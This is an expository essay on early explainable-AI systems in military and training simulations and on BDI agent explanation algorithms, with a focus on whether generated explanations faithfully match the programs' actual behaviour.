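Early versions of the game also answered questions about squads and fire teams. The developers later removed these explanations, partly to keep the player's attention on the platoons, a company commander's immediate subordinates, and partly because the explanations exposed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine.

The departures from doctrine had arisen during development because experts could not agree on how to interpret it and the schedule was tight. Van Lent and colleagues write that the departures were not apparent to someone watching the soldiers, but became visible when the program described the soldiers' tasks in words.

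Removing the explanations is defensible in a training game, because a captain might remember an incorrect account of how a squad clears a floor, and he doesn't normally direct individual squads. But removing them did not correct the squads' behaviour. The squad explanations were probably the most useful part of the feature for someone checking whether the simulated soldiers follow doctrine. They are also the best evidence that the feature reported what the program was doing, since explanations that described textbook behaviour would have caused no embarrassment.

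### Why secure the perimeter first?

The program also could not answer a question a student might well ask: "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" Its task knowledge included the sequence of the two steps but not the reason for it, so the simulated soldiers followed the sequence by rote. Critics of MYCIN had found the same gap in its medical rules.

van Lent and colleagues considered two remedies. Developers could write a reason into every task, but this would mean extra work each time somebody added or changed one. Alternatively, they could store the general principles of infantry tactics and let an automated planner work out the steps. If one principle were that an attacking unit must be safe from enemies arriving behind it, the planner would send out the security squad first for that reason. The program could then answer the student by retracing the planner's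 work.

Van Lent and colleagues preferred the planner because behaviour and explanations would come from the same source and be "guaranteed to match", but they left it for future work. The guarantee would cover the planner's decisions, but not the Control AI's reactions. The disagreements over doctrine would also remain, since somebody would still have to choose the principles.

### What the Army evaluated

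Instructors at the Infantry School at Fort Benning began using test versions of the game in the summer of 2002 and received the final version in February 2003. That year, the Army Research Institute evaluated its training value. Van Lent and colleagues report that 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value, while 18% thought it had little or none. They also report that 88% rated its fidelity, or realism, "excellent" or "adequate". The soldiers considered the behaviour of their own troops the most important aspect of fidelity.

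The evaluation did not test the explanations, and its results include nothing about them. Van Lent and colleagues planned a separate study of whether the feature met users' needs. The first system called "explainable AI" therefore went into classrooms without evidence that its explanations helped anyone.

Judging simulated soldiers by eye also has limits. In the fidelity ratings, most of the officers found the game realistic enough, although its squads departed from doctrine in ways that were hard to see.

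### One explanation system for several simulations

The original feature worked only with the AI in Full Spectrum Command. The Institute for Creative Technologies then developed a modular system that could connect to different simulations. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* (Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, 2005) describes connecting it to Full Spectrum Command and to an early version of OneSAF, another Army combat simulation.

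The system needs three kinds of information from a simulation: a definition of everything the simulated soldiers can do, the starting situation (including orders, equipment and rules of engagement), and a record of what changed during the run. It copies this information into a database. When the user picks a question, the system looks up the answer and uses a template to turn it into English.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, includes a sample conversation. The user first questions an enemy soldier called Gligoric, who is unhurt at 2:26 on the simulation's clock and dead by 4:16. The user then questions Private Evans, whose fire team has orders to clear a room in a post office. At 2:32, Evans is moving into position outside the room and shooting at someone 125 metres from its door. The user may now suspect that Evans's team was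 involved in Gligoric's death, but has to put the story together from separate facts.

In one odd exchange, the user jumps to 4:16 and Gligoric reports, "I am currently withdrawing." Asked about his health at the same moment, he replies that he has been killed. The two answers probably come from separate database entries, and the system doesn't check one against the other.

Gomboc and colleagues list 18 questions that the system could answer with data from at least one of the two simulations, none of which is a "why" question. The project's ambitions were much broader. In *Explaining Intelligent Behavior in Military Simulations for Analysis and Tutoring*, van Lent, Core and colleagues report a master list of over a hundred types of question, drawn from recordings of after-action reviews, discussions with experts and work with the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Taylor and colleagues,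 who were extending VISTA at about the same time, also concluded that a trace of an agent's behaviour could not answer everything users asked.

### A grenade without a motive

Before a fire team in OneSAF enters a room, one of its soldiers throws in a grenade. A human soldier could explain that this suppresses enemy fire, but the simulation stores the throw as a step in a procedure, without a goal. The explanation system therefore can't answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?" or suggest another way to suppress enemy fire.

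Some decisions are even harder to explain. OneSAF's developers built complex behaviours from simpler ones in a readable format, but wrote the simplest behaviours directly in Java. Some of these make decisions, such as the order in which soldiers enter a room. To explain why the soldiers Morphy and Bisguier go in first, the system would have to understand the Java code.

OneSAF also has behaviour agents, small programs that react to events independently of a soldier's task. One of them controls the soldier's weapon, aiming and firing whenever he perceives an enemy, the rules of engagement permit firing, and he has ammunition. If a soldier shoots someone while clearing a room, "because I was clearing the room" may not explain the shot, since the weapon agent might have fired in the same way if he had been guarding a road. Gomboc and colleagues recommended that simulation logs distinguish reactions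 from planned actions and orders, and record which conditions triggered each reaction.

### Errors that begin in the log

The version of OneSAF that the team used did not record which complex behaviour a unit was carrying out, so the researchers entered the phases of the mission and their times by hand. The system combined these with the original plan to answer questions about a unit's task. Gomboc and colleagues warn that this gives wrong answers when events depart from the plan. If a unit had to withdraw, for instance, the system could report that the unit was still carrying out its original task.

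In one sample of Full Spectrum Command's log, the game created a task and updated it several times within two thousandths of a second. The game was only filling in the details, but a system that took each entry literally would report that the unit had repeatedly changed its mind. A unit might really change its mind during a battle, so the system can't ignore all repeated updates. Gomboc and colleagues therefore suggested marking entries that together make up a single action.

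Even a complete log may not produce a satisfying explanation. Neither simulation recorded how soldiers chose their routes. Such programs usually calculate routes with a version of A*, a standard search algorithm. Gomboc and colleagues doubted that an explanation based on A* would be compelling, because people don't plan routes that way. A made-up explanation about staying behind cover would probably sound more convincing.

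They concluded that developers need to plan for explanations from the start, and that adding the necessary features later is not feasible without extensively revising the simulation.

### Three ways to import behaviour

A developer who wants to explain an existing simulation may have no control over how it represents behaviour. Core and colleagues describe three options, which differ in how much the simulation already contains and how much work remains.

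| Method | Most suitable for | Main cost | After a change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic import | Programs that plan | The simulation must already represent goals, preconditions and effects | Import the behaviour again |
| Semi-automatic import | Programs made of rules | Someone must find and label these elements in the rules | Check the labels and import again |
| Description by hand | Ordinary procedures | An expert must supply whatever is missing | Make the same change in the description |

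Rules need labels because their conditions serve different purposes. A rule for firing a weapon might require that the soldier has ammunition, that no friendly soldier is in the way, and that the rule has not already been applied to this target. The first is a precondition of firing, the second gives a reason to hold fire when it is not met, and the third is internal bookkeeping. Without labels, the system might explain that the soldier fired because an internal variable was set to zero.

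A description written by hand can be unfaithful from the start, even if it solves the grenade problem for the user. An expert would add the goal of suppressing enemy fire, and the system could give it as the reason for the throw. That answer would teach the student correct tactics and might also explain why the designers included the grenade. But the simulated soldier throws it because the throw is the next step in the procedure. If someone re-ran the procedure with no enemies in the room, as Debrief re-ran its pilot's decisions with facts removed, he would presumably still throw it.

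### How a description and the code drift apart

A description that is correct at first can become wrong when the code changes. Suppose the code for clearing a building starts the assault once the perimeter is secure, and the hand-built description gives the same condition. A developer then finds that some assaults start too late and changes the code so that they begin after two minutes regardless of the perimeter, but nobody updates the description.

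In the next exercise, the security squad happens to finish just before the two minutes are up. When a student asks why the assault began, the system finds the old condition in the description, confirms from the log that the perimeter was secure, and gives that as the reason, even though the assault began because the time was up.

A developer could look for such errors by comparing the description with many logged runs. An assault that began before the perimeter was secure would reveal an error. But if the security squad always finished in time, every run would fit both the old description and the new code. The developer would have to delay the squad deliberately to expose the difference.

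Core and colleagues knew this risk from the hand-written explanation routines of earlier expert systems. Semi-automatic import reduces it by storing the labels alongside the rules, where a developer who edits a rule is likely to see them. Core and colleagues point out that developers may still not update the labels. Automatic import removes the need to maintain a second description, but someone still has to repeat the import after each change.

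### The doctor who stopped trusting the captain

Core and colleagues also connected the system to Virtual Humans, a simulation that teaches negotiation and cultural awareness. The student plays an Army captain whose unit is planning an operation against insurgents. A clinic in the same neighbourhood is in danger, but its doctor, a simulated character, wants to stay. The captain has to persuade the doctor to move the clinic.

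Two models control the doctor's behaviour. One covers physical actions, such as treating patients, and includes their preconditions and effects. For example, running the clinic in its current location requires supplies, safe patients and neutrality between the two sides. This model seemed suitable for automatic import, but the researchers found bugs in it while importing it, so they describe the import as semi-automatic. With the bugs fixed, they expected to automate it fully. Translating a model into explanations is also useful for finding bugs, because someone has to examine what the model contains.

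The other model consists of hundreds of Soar rules for the doctor's conversation and reasoning. Labelling them all would have taken too long, so the researchers began with those that govern trust. The doctor's trust depends on what Core and colleagues call familiarity (how well he feels he knows the captain), credibility (whether he believes the captain is truthful) and solidarity (whether he thinks they share the same goals).

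The researchers linked the rule behind each step in this reasoning to an English paraphrase, such as "the negotiation failed because you lost the trust of the doctor". They didn't need experiments like Debrief's because people, unlike Soar programs, can read Soar rules. The paraphrases are easier to understand than the rules but, like any hand-written descriptions, can stop matching what they describe.

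In a sample session, the captain says that the clinic is not safe. The doctor asks whether the Americans are going to attack, the captain admits that they are, and the doctor refuses to move. Afterwards, an automated tutor tells the student to investigate what went wrong. The student asks the doctor why the negotiation failed, and the doctor replies that he no longer trusted the captain. Through further questions, the student learns that the doctor's solidarity with the captain decreased because the captain had committed himself to an act the doctor did not want.

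Unlike the OneSAF system, this one can answer "why" questions, but each answer covers only one step. A "why" question appears only after the student has asked the corresponding question about what happened. The student can also ask about the 16 actions and 17 states of the world in the physical model. From the answers, a student could learn that cooperating with the captain may affect the doctor's neutrality, and that local people, rather than American troops, could move the clinic.

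The tutor concludes that admitting to the attack reduced the doctor's trust and caused the negotiation to fail. The log records that drop in trust, but it also records an earlier one, when the captain confirmed that he wanted to move the clinic. Somebody would have to rerun the conversation without one of those statements to find out whether the admission alone would have ended the negotiation.

The researchers built the prototype around this one conversation and marked its teaching points by hand. They planned to evaluate the tutor and the explanations with the Army Research Institute but had no results yet.

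### Questioning a rifleman

Core and colleagues also wanted to use explanations to check that simulated soldiers behave realistically and follow doctrine. This validation matters particularly when the military uses a simulation to predict the outcome of a real operation. Observers who can't question the simulated soldiers have to watch many runs and wait for a mistake.

Core and colleagues give the example of a rifleman who fires without checking his rules of engagement. In most situations the rules permit him to fire, so he looks like a rifleman who checks them. The fault shows only when he fires and the rules forbid it. They propose asking him about a single shot instead, to see whether his reasoning included checking the rules.

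A faithful answer about one shot could reveal the fault immediately, even if that shot was permitted, while an observer might have to watch many encounters to find it. If the rules forbade firing in one of every 50 encounters, an observer who watched 50 independent encounters would still have a 36% chance of missing the fault (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and would need to watch around 150 to reduce that chance to about 5%. The squad explanations in Full Spectrum Command had already exposed departures from doctrine that observers could not see, which supports the proposal.

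However, the method works only if the answer depends on what the rifleman did. If an expert wrote the description by hand and assumed that riflemen always check their rules, the system would list the check among the rifleman's reasons even if the code never performed it. The observer would then approve the faulty rifleman with more confidence than before.

In OneSAF, weapon agents decide when to fire, but Gomboc and colleagues report that these agents provide no way for an explanation system to access their reasons for acting. The system can answer "What are your rules of engagement?", but the rules are part of the starting situation, so a rifleman who ignores them would give the same answer as one who obeys them. A more reliable test would be to recreate the moment before the shot, change the rules to forbid firing, and see whether the rifleman still fires.

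## Training characters that explain actions by their beliefs and goals

Suppose a trainee commands a virtual fire crew, and one of the firefighters ignores an order. The firefighter may have misunderstood it or refused because it was dangerous. If the trainee can't find out which, he won't know whether to give clearer orders or safer ones next time. The Army's explanation systems could rarely provide this kind of explanation, because the simulations often did not store the soldiers' reasons.

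Maaike Harbers and John-Jules Meyer at Utrecht University and Karel van den Bosch at TNO, a Dutch research organization, avoided this problem by writing their own characters as BDI agents. Between 2009 and 2012, they and their colleagues built firefighters, a cook, a job applicant and a teammate for a computer game, and tested most of the characters' explanations on people.

Harbers, Broekens and colleagues argue in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that the beliefs and goals that produce a character's behaviour should also explain it. They object that Debrief only works out what the simulated pilot's beliefs must have been, without access to its actual beliefs. This understates what Debrief does, since it recalls values recorded during the mission and re-runs the pilot's own rules on them. Still, reading the reasons directly from the program is much simpler if the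 program contains them.

### One hierarchy for acting and explaining

The designer starts by breaking the character's main task into subtasks, and those into smaller subtasks, until only actions remain. Each subtask has a condition that must hold before the character takes it on. In the program, the tasks become goals and the conditions become beliefs, which gives a goal-plan tree like the parcel robot's. The group wrote these trees in the BDI languages 2APL and GOAL, so the tree that describes the job also controls the character.

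A goal can relate to the items below it in four ways. With *all*, the character must achieve every item, and with *seq*, it must do so in a fixed order. With *one*, it must achieve exactly one item. With *if*, it pursues an item only when it holds certain beliefs.

For example, a firefighter at a burning house has the main goal of dealing with the incident safely. Because he smells gas, he adopts the subgoal of measuring the danger of explosion. To do this, he must go to the fire truck, get the explosion meter and take a reading, in that order. He goes to the truck because he believes the meter is there.

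The program logs each action together with the beliefs and goals behind it. If the trainee later asks why the firefighter went to the truck, the program could recite everything above that action in the tree, but in a large tree this would take a long time and include much that the trainee already knows. Harbers and colleagues instead compared simple algorithms that each pick out one element:

- The parent goal (G+1): "I wanted to measure the danger of explosion."
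- The higher goal, two levels up (G+2): "I wanted to deal with the incident safely."
- The enabling belief (B+1): "I believed the explosion meter was in the truck."
- The higher belief, which enabled the parent goal (B+2): "I smelled gas."
- The next step (Gnext): "I wanted to take the explosion meter."

All five answers are true of this firefighter, but they suit different people. A trainee who hadn't noticed the gas learns most from the higher belief, and one who doesn't know the equipment learns more from the enabling belief. The higher goal is nearly useless here because it would explain almost anything a firefighter does. None of the algorithms accounts for what the person asking already knows. Michael Winikoff, who later worked on explanations for BDI agents, objected that the algorithms are fixed patterns rather than a general algorithm.

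### What the log can miss

Interruptions make it hard to keep the log accurate. If the character notes each action after doing it, it may be interrupted before it makes the note. A firefighter who puts out a fire and then spots a victim might rush off to help before noting it, return with no record that the fire is out, and try to put it out again. If he makes the note before acting, he may record something he never did. The programmer can combine the action and the note into a single step that nothing can interrupt, or change the interpreter (the program that runs the agent) so that it keeps the log.

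Even an accurate log can leave out part of the reason. Suppose the interpreter goes through three rules in order and uses the first one that applies:

1. If there is a danger of explosion, fight the fire.
2. If there is a victim, rescue the victim.
3. If there is a fire, fight the fire.

If there is both a victim and a danger of explosion, the firefighter fights the fire and can truthfully cite the danger. Like the parcel robot, he can't explain the priority, which exists only in the order of the rules. If there is neither, he fights the fire under rule 3, and the enabling belief is "there was a fire". But he would have done something else if there had been a victim, so the absence of a victim was part of his reason. The explanation omits this because the algorithm uses only the condition of the rule that fired.

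### Which answers people preferred

Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, compared four of the algorithms by testing them on 20 people who did not know the job of a leading firefighter. The participants received a briefing about a house fire and a list of 16 actions that the leading firefighter took. For each action, they chose which of four explanations they found most useful for understanding the job. The table shows how often they chose each kind.

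| Relation of the action to its parent goal | Number of actions | Enabling belief | Parent goal | Higher goal | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 3 | 97% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| One | 4 | 85% | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| All | 5 | 50% | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| Seq | 4 | 34% | 43% | 14% | 10% |

Over all 16 actions, the enabling belief received about 64% of the choices. Its share was highest for *one* and *if* actions, where the character could have done something else and the belief explains why it didn't. For example, if a firefighter uses foam because there is no water, his goal of putting out the fire doesn't explain the choice of foam, since he would have the same goal if there were water. In a sequence, the enabling belief is often only that the previous step is finished, which tells a trainee little.

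*Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* discusses this study alongside two others. In one of those two, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played a 20-minute scenario about a fire aboard a ship. They then explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words, in the way they thought would help trainees most. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. Harbers and colleagues could classify every element as a belief or a goal, though they don't claim this is the only possible classification.

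The instructors also chose from ready-made explanations of the same actions, and they favoured goals. For the nine *seq* actions, they chose the parent goal 51% of the time and the enabling belief 28%. For the three *all* actions, they chose the higher goal half the time and the enabling belief 13% of the time.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices preferred explanations that gave beliefs because they can often guess a goal from the situation but could not have worked out the belief. Experts may forget how much a novice can guess, or may pay more attention to the overall plan.

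The two groups may differ less than this suggests. For *seq* actions, their choices were similar, with the parent goal first and the enabling belief second. The novices' list also included seven *one* and *if* actions, for which the novices clearly preferred beliefs, while the instructors' list included no actions of either type. The clearest difference is on the *all* actions, but it is based on three actions in one study and five in the other, taken from different scenarios.

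In the remaining study, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues asked 30 people to rate explanations of a virtual cook's actions. The cook made pancakes, a task for which experts are easy to find. Ten people rated only parent goals, ten only enabling beliefs and ten only next steps. On a usefulness scale from 1 to 5, parent goals averaged about 3.0, enabling beliefs 2.6 and next steps 2.3 over the ten actions in the analysis.

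However, the next step was the best explanation for actions of the *all* type, scoring 3.4 against 3.2 for the parent goal. For instance, a cook who takes out the flour as part of gathering the ingredients explains this better by mentioning the batter he is about to mix. The next step scored only 2.0 for *one* actions and 1.8 for *seq* actions. The best kind of explanation depended on the type of action, as Broekens and colleagues had expected, but not in the way they had predicted.

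None of these scores is high. The best score for each action type was between 2.9 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The midpoint of that scale is 3, although Harbers and colleagues describe these scores as above "the average of 2.5". One element was probably too little to explain an action. When the participants could pick elements from the cook's goal tree themselves, they chose 1.7 on average and often combined a belief with a goal. Broekens and colleagues concluded that every action seems to need at least one element besides its parent goal.

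The group therefore recommended giving the parent goal and the enabling belief together by default. The firefighter would say he went to the truck because he wanted to measure the danger of explosion and believed the meter was there. This seems a sensible reading of the results, but none of the three studies asked people to compare the combination with a single element, because every ready-made explanation contained only one.

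### Working with an agent that explains itself

People may like an explanation that doesn't improve their performance. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues tested whether explanations affect performance in Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which a person and an agent have to deliver coloured blocks from several rooms in a given order as quickly as possible. The players can't see each other. Each sees only the blocks in his current room and can carry one block at a time. Without coordination, both may search the same room or deliver the same colour.

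The agent, written in GOAL, followed two main rules. If it knew where to find a block the team needed, it adopted the goal of delivering that block. Otherwise, it adopted the goal of checking the next room that nobody had checked or was checking. It also took its human partner's messages into account and changed its plans when a room did not contain what it expected.

Sixteen people each played two sessions, one with explanations and one without, and half had the explanations first. In both sessions the agent reported what it saw and did, such as which room it was going to. In the session with explanations, it also gave its goal, saying, for example, that it was going to Room B3 to search for an orange block.

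Teams took an average of 596 seconds with explanations and 593 without, with standard deviations of 118 and 81 seconds. Because times varied so much, an experiment with 16 people could easily have missed a real difference of a minute in either direction, but it provides no evidence that the explanations made teams faster.

Participants did prefer the session with explanations in some respects. Fifteen of the 16 thought the agent had given just enough information, compared with six in the session without explanations. They also reported a better idea of what the agent was doing, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7 against 5.1, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of how well they understood the reasons for its behaviour hardly changed, at 5.9 against 5.7, even though the explanations gave reasons. An explanation such as "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block"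 may have helped mainly by telling participants more about what the agent was doing.

Harbers and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the explanations did not affect speed. People may have lost as much time reading the longer messages as they gained from better coordination. Many also assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, and it did, so the explanations had little to correct. Luck in finding blocks and confusion between similar colours, such as yellow and light green, added noise. The task may also have been too simple, because people could usually guess the agent's goal from what it did.

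The last of these seems the most plausible. An agent that enters a room in a game about finding blocks is probably looking for a block. Explanations should matter more when the agent does something its partner would not expect. Harbers and colleagues proposed a follow-up with an agent that is colour-blind or can't process certain messages. That would be a better test, because the person would have to learn about a weakness that isn't immediately clear from the agent's actions.

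### A job applicant with nothing to say

The job applicant example shows how much depends on how a designer draws the tree. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer describe a training scenario in which the student plays an employer negotiating terms of employment with a virtual applicant. People often make the mistake of asking only what the other side wants, such as a certain salary, and not why. An employer who learns that the applicant has a mortgage to pay may find a solution that suits both, perhaps a lower monthly salary with a yearly bonus.

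The researchers first organized the applicant's goals by the stages of a negotiation. When he proposed a 40-hour week, he explained that he wanted to explore both sides' wishes on working hours, because he wanted to explore all wishes. When he accepted a good offer, he explained that he wanted to go through the bidding phase. These answers describe the procedure correctly, but an employer learns nothing about the applicant from them.

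Harbers and colleagues then rebuilt the tree around his personal goals, and they report that he behaves exactly as before. In the new version, he proposes 40 hours because he doesn't want to work more than that, since he needs time to prepare for a trip. He accepts a good offer because he wants to travel around the world in a year. The researchers judged the new explanations much more useful "on face validity" but gave no scores from users.

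To help designers notice such problems earlier, they split the question "Why did you perform this action?" into five:

- What goal did you try to achieve?
- Why do you want to achieve it?
- Why does this action achieve it?
- Why did you act at that moment?
- Why did you do this and not something else?

A goal tree answers the first question well. The second is harder because the next goal up the tree may only name a larger part of the procedure, as it did for the applicant. The third needs knowledge about the world, such as what an explosion meter is for, and the fifth may need preferences. A character can often act well without storing that knowledge or those preferences.

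The same question can also have answers at different levels. Someone may leave a note on a colleague's desk so that the colleague will find it, or to remind him of something. Harbers and colleagues call these levels *contexts* of explanation, which include physical, psychological, social and organizational contexts. The applicant's first tree used a procedural context when the student needed a psychological one.

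### Writing a program so that it explains well

The explanations produced from any goal tree depend on how the designer arranged it, and the applicant is an extreme case. Harbers and colleagues point out that a designer can often move an action from one parent goal to another without changing what the character does, but an algorithm that reports the parent goal will then give a different reason. They advise designers to give goals meaningful content and to structure the tree carefully, even where the structure doesn't affect behaviour.

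Some of Harbers and colleagues' advice adds material mainly for the explanation. In one example, a character takes money and then either cycles or drives to the shop to buy ingredients. Their trees allow only one relation between a goal and the items below it, so the designer has to add the goal "go to the shop" above cycling and driving. The parent-goal algorithm then produces "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop." They accept the extra goal because it keeps the tree easy to interpret, but recommend that the algorithm skip it and report the higher goal of buying ingredients.

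They also suggest adding background beliefs that the character always holds. For example, fetching an explosion meter could require the firefighter to believe that it measures the danger of explosion. This requirement is always met, so it never changes what he does, but the belief would be useful in an explanation to a trainee who doesn't know the equipment.

Background beliefs make it harder to judge whether an explanation is faithful. The program checks the condition before the firefighter fetches the meter, so if someone applied Debrief's test and deleted the belief, the firefighter would stay where he was and the belief would count as a reason. But the designer added the belief only so that the firefighter could mention it, and the firefighter would have behaved the same way if the program had never included the condition. The test can't show why the designer made the program depend on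 the belief.

The wording of a goal has even less connection with behaviour, because the program uses it only as a label. If a designer renamed the goal "measure the danger of explosion" to "impress the commander" everywhere it appeared, the firefighter would act the same way but give a different reason. Generating behaviour and explanations from one tree guarantees that the explanation refers to a goal the program used, but the designer still has to choose a name that fits what the goal does.

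Harbers and colleagues don't require their models to resemble human reasoning, as long as the explanations are useful. That would be enough for a computer opponent in an ordinary game, but trainees are supposed to learn how real firefighters or job applicants think, so it matters whether the tree resembles a person's reasons. Redesigning a tree for explanation can improve the resemblance or reduce it. An applicant who wants time to prepare for a trip is more believable than one who wants to complete the bidding phase. A shopper who has separate goals of buying ingredients, going to the shop and cycling there is probably less believable than one who just cycles to buy ingredients.

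Trees with different reasons can produce the same behaviour, so watching the characters won't show which tree is more human. A better check is to ask experts to explain the actions before they see the tree, as the group did with the naval instructors. Changing the circumstances that the reason refers to would be better still. If a real applicant wants short hours so that he can prepare for a trip, an employer who offers him two months' unpaid leave before the trip might persuade him to work longer hours until the leave starts.

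The virtual applicant may not respond in this way, because his new version behaves exactly like the old one, whose goals did not include a trip. Unless the programmers had already made time off count in his judgement of an offer, he would keep asking for 40 hours, even if a student had learned to ask about his interests and made an offer to suit them.

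## A general algorithm for explaining BDI agents

Harbers and colleagues' algorithms each take an element from a fixed place in the goal tree, such as the parent goal. Michael Winikoff and his colleagues wanted a program that would search the whole tree and collect everything relevant to an action, including the agent's preferences. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) summarizes this method, which they had published in full a year earlier. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends it to contrastive questions ("why did you do X instead of F?"), where F, the foil, is what the agent did not do.

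### A tree for getting coffee

The running example is an agent that wants coffee at a university. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, from a machine that works only with a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has a machine in her office that makes decent free coffee, but the agent can use it only when she is there. A shop sells good coffee at a price. The tree looks like this, with the type of each goal in italics:

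- Get coffee (*one*)
  - Get kitchen coffee (*seq*), if a staff card is available
    - Get a staff card (*one*)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if one is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Get office coffee (*seq*), if Ann is in her office
    - Go to the office, get a pod, get the coffee
  - Get shop coffee (*seq*), if the agent has money
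    - Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

Every node in such a tree is either an action or a goal. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The types *all*, *seq* and *one* work as in Harbers and colleagues' trees: the agent does every item below an *all* or *seq* goal, but only one available item below a *one* goal. Winikoff adds two more kinds of choice:

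- *sone*: the agent goes through the items in a fixed order and takes the first one whose condition holds.
- *xone*: the agent chooses one item, and the designer has indicated that no two of the conditions can hold at once.

The algorithm treats the three kinds of choice differently because each gives a different reason for the option the agent took.

### What goes into an explanation

Let X be the action that the user asks about. The explanation, E(X), is a set of factors. Each factor is a desire (D), a belief (B) or a valuing (V), and the set has four parts:

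E(X) = goals ∪ requirements ∪ excluded options ∪ valuings

- goals = {D:G | G is a goal above X, of type *all* or *seq*}
- requirements = {B:c | c is a precondition of X or of an action before X, or a condition on X or on a goal above X}
- excluded options = {B:¬c | c is the condition of an option that the agent could not use, at a choice above X}
- valuings = {V:S<T | at a *one* goal above X, the agent took option T although option S was available}

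The goals don't include choices because the option below a choice is more informative. For example, "I want to get office coffee" already implies "I want to get coffee".

The requirements leave out any precondition that an earlier action was certain to make true. For example, the agent must be at the shop to get coffee there, but the explanation doesn't mention this because the agent has just gone to the shop.

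The type of choice determines which excluded options the algorithm reports. At a *one* goal, it reports every option whose condition failed. At a *sone* goal, it reports only the failed options that come before the one the agent took, because the agent never reached the later ones. At an *xone* goal, it reports none, because the condition of the chosen option already rules out the others.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was available too, and the agent had money, but Ann was out. If a user asks "why did you get your own card?", the algorithm produces six factors. In English, these are that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, believed a staff card was available, knew that Ann was not in her office, preferred its own card to a colleague's, and preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

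The earlier version of the method had two more kinds of factor. One was a link to a later step, as in "I needed to pay at the shop in order to get coffee there." This resembles the causal links that Steve used. The other was an earlier failure. If the agent sets out for Ann's office and finds that she has left for a meeting, it goes to the shop instead. When asked why, it can say that it had money, that it prefers good coffee to bad, and that it tried to get coffee from Ann's machine and failed.

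### From six factors to two

Six factors are a lot for such a small decision. A user who asks "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" doesn't need to hear about Ann or the shop, because the agent would go to the kitchen with either card. Winikoff therefore uses the foil to filter the full explanation.

The filter depends on the goals that X and F share. Getting one's own card and getting a colleague's card both lie below "get a staff card", "get kitchen coffee" and "get coffee". They branch at the lowest of these, "get a staff card".

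| Factor in the full explanation | With "instead of a colleague's" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | Removed | This goal lies above both actions |
| A staff card was available | Removed | This is a condition on the same shared goal |
| Ann was not in her office | Removed | This concerns the choice of where to get coffee, above the point where the actions part |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Removed | This concerns the same earlier choice |
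| Had its own card | Kept | This is a requirement of the action itself |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | This concerns the choice where the actions part |

Two further filters remove nothing here. The first drops the preconditions of all actions before X. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. A person who asks about X presumably found nothing odd in the earlier steps, or they would have asked about one of those instead. The second applies to *sone* goals and drops the failed options that come before the foil. Their failure can't explain why the agent passed over the foil, since the agent would have considered the foil next.

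The filter works less well for other foils. If the user asks "why did you get your own card instead of going to Ann's office?", the obvious answer is that Ann wasn't there. But the two actions split at the top of the tree, so "get kitchen coffee" is no longer a shared goal, and the explanation keeps the choices of where to get coffee and which card to use. By Winikoff's definition, the answer again has all six factors, including the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, although the user didn't mention the shop. The filter removes factors above the point where the actions split, but doesn't check whether those at or below it are relevant to the foil.

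### When the user doesn't name a foil

People often leave the foil unsaid. "Why did you get your own card?" may mean "instead of borrowing one" or "instead of going to the shop". Winikoff's solution is to work out every valid foil, answer the question for each, and combine the answers. A factor drops out only if the filter removes it for every foil:

E(X instead of ?) = the union of E(X instead of F) over all valid foils F

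A valid foil F should be something the agent could have done instead of X. To check this exactly, a program would have to explore the possible courses of action, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree. X and F must belong to different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option.

"Get own card" has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The first leaves two factors, but each of the others leaves six, so the union has six. In Winikoff's example, a contrastive answer is therefore no shorter than the full one unless the user names the foil.

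The test also excludes some natural questions, such as why the agent is walking to the kitchen. Going to the kitchen is never the first action of an option, because the agent must get a card first, so this action has no valid foil and the union is empty. A working system would have to detect this and give the full explanation instead. It could also ask the user what they had expected, which fits Winikoff's advice to let users state the foil.

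### Preferences that the agent doesn't have

The valuings are the weakest part of the method. Whenever the agent took one option while another was available, the algorithm reports that the agent preferred the one it took, which may be false.

When both the lift and the porter are available, for example, the delivery robot takes the lift only because the lift plan comes first in its list. If the designer has drawn the choice as a *one* goal, the algorithm reports that the robot preferred the lift to the porter. If the programmer swapped the two plans, the robot would use the porter, and the algorithm would report the opposite preference. An agent that picks at random among the available plans would seem to change its preference from one parcel to the next.

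The order of the plans consistently decides between them, so it is sometimes reasonable to call it a preference. A programmer may list the cheapest plan first, and the order then stands for a preference for saving money. But the programmer may also have listed the plans in the order he thought of them. A user who hears "I preferred the lift" will probably assume that the lift was better in some way, and nothing in the tree supports this.

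Winikoff's *sone* type avoids the false valuing, because it describes an agent that takes the first available plan. If the designer uses it for the robot's choice, the algorithm reports neither a preference nor the order of the plans. If asked "why did you take the lift instead of using the porter?", the robot would say that it wanted to take the lift and that the lift was working. Both statements are true, but they don't explain the choice, since the porter was also on duty and the robot took the lift because that plan came before the porter plan.

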